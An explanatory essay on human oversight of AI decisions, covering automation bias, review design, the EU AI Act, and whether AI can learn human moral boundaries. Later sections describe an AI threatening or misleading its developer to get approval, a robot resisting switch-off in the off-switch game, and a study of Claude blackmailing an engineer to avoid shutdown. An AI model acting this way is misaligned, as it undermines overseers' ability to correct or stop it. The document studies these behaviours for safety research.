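*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that the researchers had invented but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

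| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. Even so, the most experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

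Training people about AI does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the planted errors was probably larger.

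Other research suggests that automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had paid crowdworkers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most controlled studies for using artificial checking tasks. But a contractor who has to clear a queue of posts may be more like a crowdworker than like a radiologist.

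### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and cadets 3.9 per cent. For just those rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2 per cent for civilians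 and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets' military training may explain the difference, but they were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. (The adjustment allowed for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill.)

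Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, the figure seems to cover every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

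In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone spotted fakes with 73 per cent accuracy and people alone with 55 per cent. People who could see the AI's answers reached 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all of them.

### Rare errors and little time

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say that targets appear in well below 1 per cent of cases in real cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Boredom may be one cause of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets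 are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

Deferral can reduce this problem, because true members of the category are more common among the cases a machine is unsure about than in the whole stream. But a person who reviews every proposal is looking for the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. If the miss rates from Wolfe's study applied, a reviewer would catch 93 per cent of the errors of a machine that was wrong half the time, but only 70 per cent of the errors of one that was wrong once in a hundred cases. Far fewer errors would still get through with the better machine, but tests on the worse one would overstate the share that the reviewer catches.

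Adding reviewers may help less than expected. If three people each miss 30 per cent of the errors independently, a majority vote misses about 22 per cent. If they all miss the same errors, the vote still misses 30 per cent. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who all see few true cases can develop the same bias, so combining their answers does not cancel it out.

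Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, says that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, sometimes under time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the advice moved their estimates across an important 25 per cent cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a right answer (about 7 per cent of assessments), but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

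### A rule that people cannot follow

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; published in a law journal in 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Reviewers are supposed to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it, but they often accept its errors and override it when it is right.

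Green also claims that such policies can do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing people, partly because judges remain free to disagree with it. SCHUFA defended its credit scores similarly, saying that its customers made the actual decisions.

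Before the public reviews an agency's plan, Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that its proposed oversight works. This seems right, though it would be slow, and an agency could still choose a test that favors its plan.

If oversight fails, the reviewer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human protects the technological system, even though that person may have had little control over it.

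One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters.

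Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. An officer who approved a name proposed by Lavender after checking only that the target was male would be exposed to blame in the same way.

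### When people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The hotel review experiment had the same design, but there people did badly alone and lowered the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at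 judging when to trust the AI.

In nearly all these experiments, people made the final decision on every case. Under deferral, the machine passes only some cases to a person, so a reviewer who is worse than the machine on average can still improve the result by doing better on those cases.

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women screened in Germany. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

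A Swedish trial avoided that weakness by assigning women at random. The software sent about 90 per cent of scans to one radiologist instead of the usual two, which reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it.

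These figures are good evidence that human review is not always a formality. They do not show that the combination beats the AI alone, because neither comparison included the AI alone. Screening also has advantages that moderation lacks. The radiologists are specialists doing their normal job, and a biopsy can later show whether a suspicious scan was cancer, while moderators have no comparable test for whether a joke was abusive.

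### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

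The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits, but not content moderation. The Act excludes military systems.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

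Green's objection applies to part of Article 14. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when it contained errors, so awareness of automation bias is not enough. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its requirement for effective oversight could still help a lot, but only if regulators ask for evidence that reviewers catch mistakes instead of accepting a training certificate and an override button.

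### Designing the review

A common proposal is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so committing to an answer first did not fully protect them from its mistakes.

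Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and those who judged first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first did better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored about 87 per cent alone, so its influence mostly helped. The result could easily reverse with a worse AI.

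The order affected the AI too. Its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it received the clinician's opinion with the case, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to prevent the reviewer and the AI from seeing each other's opinion before giving their own. This seems worth doing on a contested case even if it does not improve accuracy, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence them.

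Reviewers also need to see the evidence, such as the messages before a reported slur or a recent satellite picture of a building. An explanation of the machine's score is a poor substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. Some kinds of explanation may still help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in an experiment on parole decisions.

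A warning about which cases need more care can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the trial does not show which addition helped. The traffic light would be less useful on a morally contested case if all the models had learned the majority's view.

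A minimum time for each case has some indirect support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, including a forced wait and a requirement to answer first. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. A minimum time is expensive. If moderators now spend one minute on each post, requiring two would double the number of moderators needed, and they might not spend the extra minute reading.

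Reviewers must be able to reject a proposal without being punished for it. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they had little time and feared trouble with their supervisors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A system that requires a written reason for rejecting a proposal should therefore also require one for accepting it.

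Organisations can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting cases with known answers. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a 2025 study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in patient messages drafted by AI.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that misses of rare targets have been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues had some success in 2007 with short practice sessions in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. Too many planted cases could make reviewers flag innocent ones. Planted cases also need answers that hardly anyone disputes, because a reviewer who is marked wrong about a contested joke learns only whose opinion the company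 prefers.

Finally, a reviewer should be able to send back a question about the rule, as courts already do. A court in Wiesbaden paused the case of the woman refused a loan and asked the CJEU what counts as an automated decision under EU law. The answer applied to lenders and scoring companies across the EU. Getting it took more than two years, which would be far too long for a moderator, but a platform could answer most questions in days and apply a cautious default in the meantime.

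### Appeals

None of these measures helps when the machine is wrong with high confidence and so never defers the case to a person. The person affected may be the only one who notices the error. For example, a bank customer knows that a debt in their file belongs to someone with the same name, and someone who called a friend a slur in a post knows that the friend took it as a joke.

An appeal works only if people know that a decision was made about them and roughly why, and if someone considers their evidence afresh. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and forbids them to rely solely on automation. Appeals don't help when the harm is irreversible, as when a civilian is mistaken for a combatant and killed, or a pet is mistaken for a feral cat and poisoned.

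An appeal can also correct one decision and leave the rule that produced it in place. From 2015, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It often spread their annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been earning while on benefits. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that this averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his ruling in court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so few other people heard of it. The government kept using the method until November 2019, and the following year it agreed to repay about A$721 million.

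## Could a more capable AI learn the boundary itself?

Reviewers are expensive and miss many of a machine's errors, so it would help if the machine made fewer. An AI that understood people's standards well enough would leave alone the war memorial in the park and the greeting between friends without anyone correcting it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system can learn those standards that well from people.

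### The paperclip problem

Yudkowsky argues for pessimism with a deliberately dull example. A developer who wants an AI to make paperclips shows it many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples and gluesticks. The AI forms a concept of a paperclip and sorts new objects just as the developer would, so the developer gives it the goal of making paperclips. Later, when the AI is much more powerful, it considers paperclip shapes the size of a molecule. The developer never thought of these, but would have decided, after some agonising, that they weren't real paperclips. Because no example ruled them out, the AI fills the universe with them.

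Even "paperclip" becomes an unnatural category once somebody makes paperclips a goal. Testing whether the tiny shapes can hold papers together would not tell the AI whether they count as paperclips, because that depends on what the developer would have decided, and nothing about the shapes reveals that.

Having the AI ask the developer and see whether they say yes is not automatically safe because, as Yudkowsky points out, "ask", "me" and "say yes" are categories too. An AI whose goal is to hear "yes" might word the question misleadingly, threaten the developer, or build a copy of the developer that agrees to everything. The developer could add examples to rule out all three, but would then be relying on examples again. Asking may still work well in ordinary use. For example, a moderation model that passes a doubtful post to a person has no goal of getting a particular answer.

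### Sorting and searching

The danger depends heavily on what a system does with its concept. Suppose a paperclip classifier is wrong about one object in 10,000 and gives each of those objects a score of 0.99, while real paperclips never score above 0.95. If it sorts 100,000 objects on a conveyor belt, it makes about ten mistakes. If a machine uses the same classifier to search 100,000 designs for the highest score, it will almost certainly choose one of the ten or so mistakes, and if it then builds a million copies of that design, all of them will be wrong.

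A weed sprayer sorts whatever plants are in the field, so it encounters borderline cases by chance. An AI told to write the most profitable advertisement that a spam filter will accept searches through possible advertisements, and its best results will tend to be ones that the filter accepts but readers would consider spam. Spammers already search this way, so even a classifier that only sorts may have to handle the results of their search.

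Image classifiers provide some evidence of how this happens. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on human and machine concepts, describes classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but confidently label them toasters after someone adds carefully chosen noise that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues narrowed this kind of gap by training classifiers on each picture at several resolutions at once. Attackers then had to make changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. It is harder to say what a developer could add to bring a classifier's concept of abuse closer to ours.

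### Do different minds find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more hopeful view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, some concepts summarise the world so well that very different minds should converge on them. If "harmful" were such a concept, a capable AI would probably learn roughly the same concept we have.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind can be sure that another has its concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice's variable, Λ, is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

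- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone reveals Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the container, and someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing about the molecules at one end from the motion of those at the other.

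Bob's variable has to account for everything the two ends share, so it must contain their shared temperature, whatever he calls it. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice can therefore be sure he has her concept only if it can be determined from either observation alone. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

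Many morally loaded categories may fail the redundancy condition. Whether a slur is a greeting can depend on one earlier message, and that information may appear nowhere else in the exchange. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob could work out Alice's concept, not that he would act on it. The Australian government and RSPCA Australia, for example, understand each other's definitions of a feral cat but still use different ones.

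Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge, citing as evidence that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, attributes such convergence almost entirely to similarities between the systems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between and compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved a similar shape because both animals had to swim fast. That shape also depended on having a spine, and squid, which have no spine, look quite different.

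An AI trained on human writing has much in common with us, so all three views imply that it will agree with us about ordinary cases. The views differ over whether that agreement would survive a powerful search for extreme cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open which view is right about the concept "good".

### Keeping several readings alive

Another approach assumes that the examples will never be enough. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call it "model splintering" when concepts that work in one model of the world fail in another. Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which *concept extrapolation key posts* defines as extending a concept safely from a narrow training situation to a more general one.

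In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents to reach a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had fit the training levels equally well. Armstrong wants a system to form both interpretations, notice when they conflict, and then ask which one people meant or act cautiously.

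One cautious method is to add the logarithms of the two goals. Suppose a system trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether it should make people happy or make more videos. It has 100 units of effort, and its success at each goal is proportional to the effort it spends. If it spends x units on people, its combined score is

ln x + ln(100 − x)

This is highest at x = 50. Spending everything on videos would make the score infinitely bad, so people are sure to get some of the benefit, but half the effort is wasted.

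For feral cats, "has no owner" and "lives in the wild" agree about most animals but disagree about a cat that four households feed. A system that kept both readings would refer that cat to a person even if the majority's label were perfectly predictable, which makes the method attractive for finding contested cases. But the system can't flag a conflict with a reading it never formed, and two readings that agree may both be wrong. It can have someone pick out the cat from two photographs, but it may have no way to explain the difference between two very abstract concepts. Armstrong also accepts that there may be no single correct way to extend a word such as "liberty" to new situations.

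### Why would it wait for an answer?

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, to show why a capable system might let people stop it. In the game, a robot's objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

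Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

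Let p be the probability that the action is good and e the rate at which the human decides wrongly. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10p − 10e. Waiting is better than acting only when e < 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
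|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The robot waits only while it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is, a condition similar to the deferral rule Mozannar and Sontag derived. As it learns more about people, it has less reason to wait. That is fine if it has learned correctly, but a robot that starts from a false assumption can become just as confident.

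The human also needs to know enough about the situation. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues showed that when the human sees only part of it, the robot's best choice may be to avoid being switched off, even if the human reasons perfectly. The original game also has only one human, so it doesn't determine who should hold the switch when people disagree about a boundary.

### How closely do language models match people?

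When Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips in 2008, no AI could explain why the same word is an insult in one conversation and a greeting in another. Language models now give competent moral explanations. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. This is strong evidence that such models have learned something about our moral concepts, but convincing advice doesn't show that a model would draw a boundary where its readers would.

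Also in 2025, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues compared models' judgements with people's on 1,618 real-life dilemmas, recording how human opinion divided on each one. The models reproduced the human judgements when there was a strong consensus, but the match got much worse as people disagreed more. The models' explanations also relied on a narrower range of values than people's did. When the researchers steered the models with profiles of the values people had expressed, the match improved by 64 per cent, so the models could represent more disagreement than their default answers suggested.

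Wording can also change a model's judgement. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded to ask the opposite. A moderation model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Is this post abusive?" and to "Is this post acceptable?" In Chance and Chang's 2026 audit, models often agreed with the targeted communities about reclaimed slurs only slightly more than they would have by chance. Newer models may do better on these tests.

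### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Other experiments have tested whether models can carry a standard into unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

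| Extra training | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model only advised people in that data and never faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to better fit Anthropic's constitution.

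Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in the blackmail tests seemed to improve its behavior in such cases more than in general. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that examples alone may not determine what a model learns from them. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

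Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules. With bare rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify harm 20 per cent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 per cent. A platform that gives a model a moderation policy should therefore probably try including the policy's reasons. But as the cheese experiment showed, whoever writes the reasons also influences where the boundary falls in cases nobody has discussed.

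Hardly anyone defends blackmail, so these experiments are evidence that a model can extend an agreed standard, but they don't test contested ones. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A good written explanation may therefore reveal less about how the model reached its decision.

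### Predicting the line and drawing it

Suppose an AI could predict perfectly how any group of people would classify any item. It might predict that 55 per cent of Australians would spare the cat that four households feed, that 70 per cent would do so after hearing both sides, and that 40 per cent of people who live beside a nature reserve would. Somebody would still have to decide which figure should count, if any.

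Similarly, a perfect opinion poll would not make elections unnecessary. An election lets people change their minds until they vote and gives them a way to remove whoever they chose last time. Likewise, a court clerk who could predict all of a judge's sentences would still have no authority to impose them.

Accurate prediction does justify a more limited role for the AI. People with authority over a standard can let an AI apply it, as they already let moderators do, provided they can inspect its decisions, overrule them and withdraw the permission. This is easiest to defend when nearly everyone would agree about a case. If the AI predicts that people would be divided, it should tell those in charge that they need to decide.

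A stronger argument for letting an AI draw the line is that its moral judgement might be better than ours. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each reach after ideal reflection. Hubinger considers the choice between them close and would probably pick Claude's, but remains very worried about future systems.

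An AI that only predicts people's judgements cannot improve on them. An AI that recognised the old English rule on rape in marriage as wrong would have scored badly against court records from before 1991. An AI with worse moral judgement would also have scored badly, so researchers could not have used those records to tell which AI had the better judgement.

People could still have considered the AI's arguments, as they did the campaigners' arguments against the rule. An AI that finds a boundary mistaken can present its reasons and leave the change to people entitled to make it. This is slower than letting the AI decide, and the old boundary continues to harm people during the delay. But if the AI is mistaken, people have a chance to notice before it acts.

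Even an AI that only gives advice can change where people draw a boundary if millions of them consult it. Their opinions may drift towards its own, which would make its predictions of what they think more accurate. Anyone who uses those predictions to set a standard should also ask for the opinions of people who have not seen its advice.
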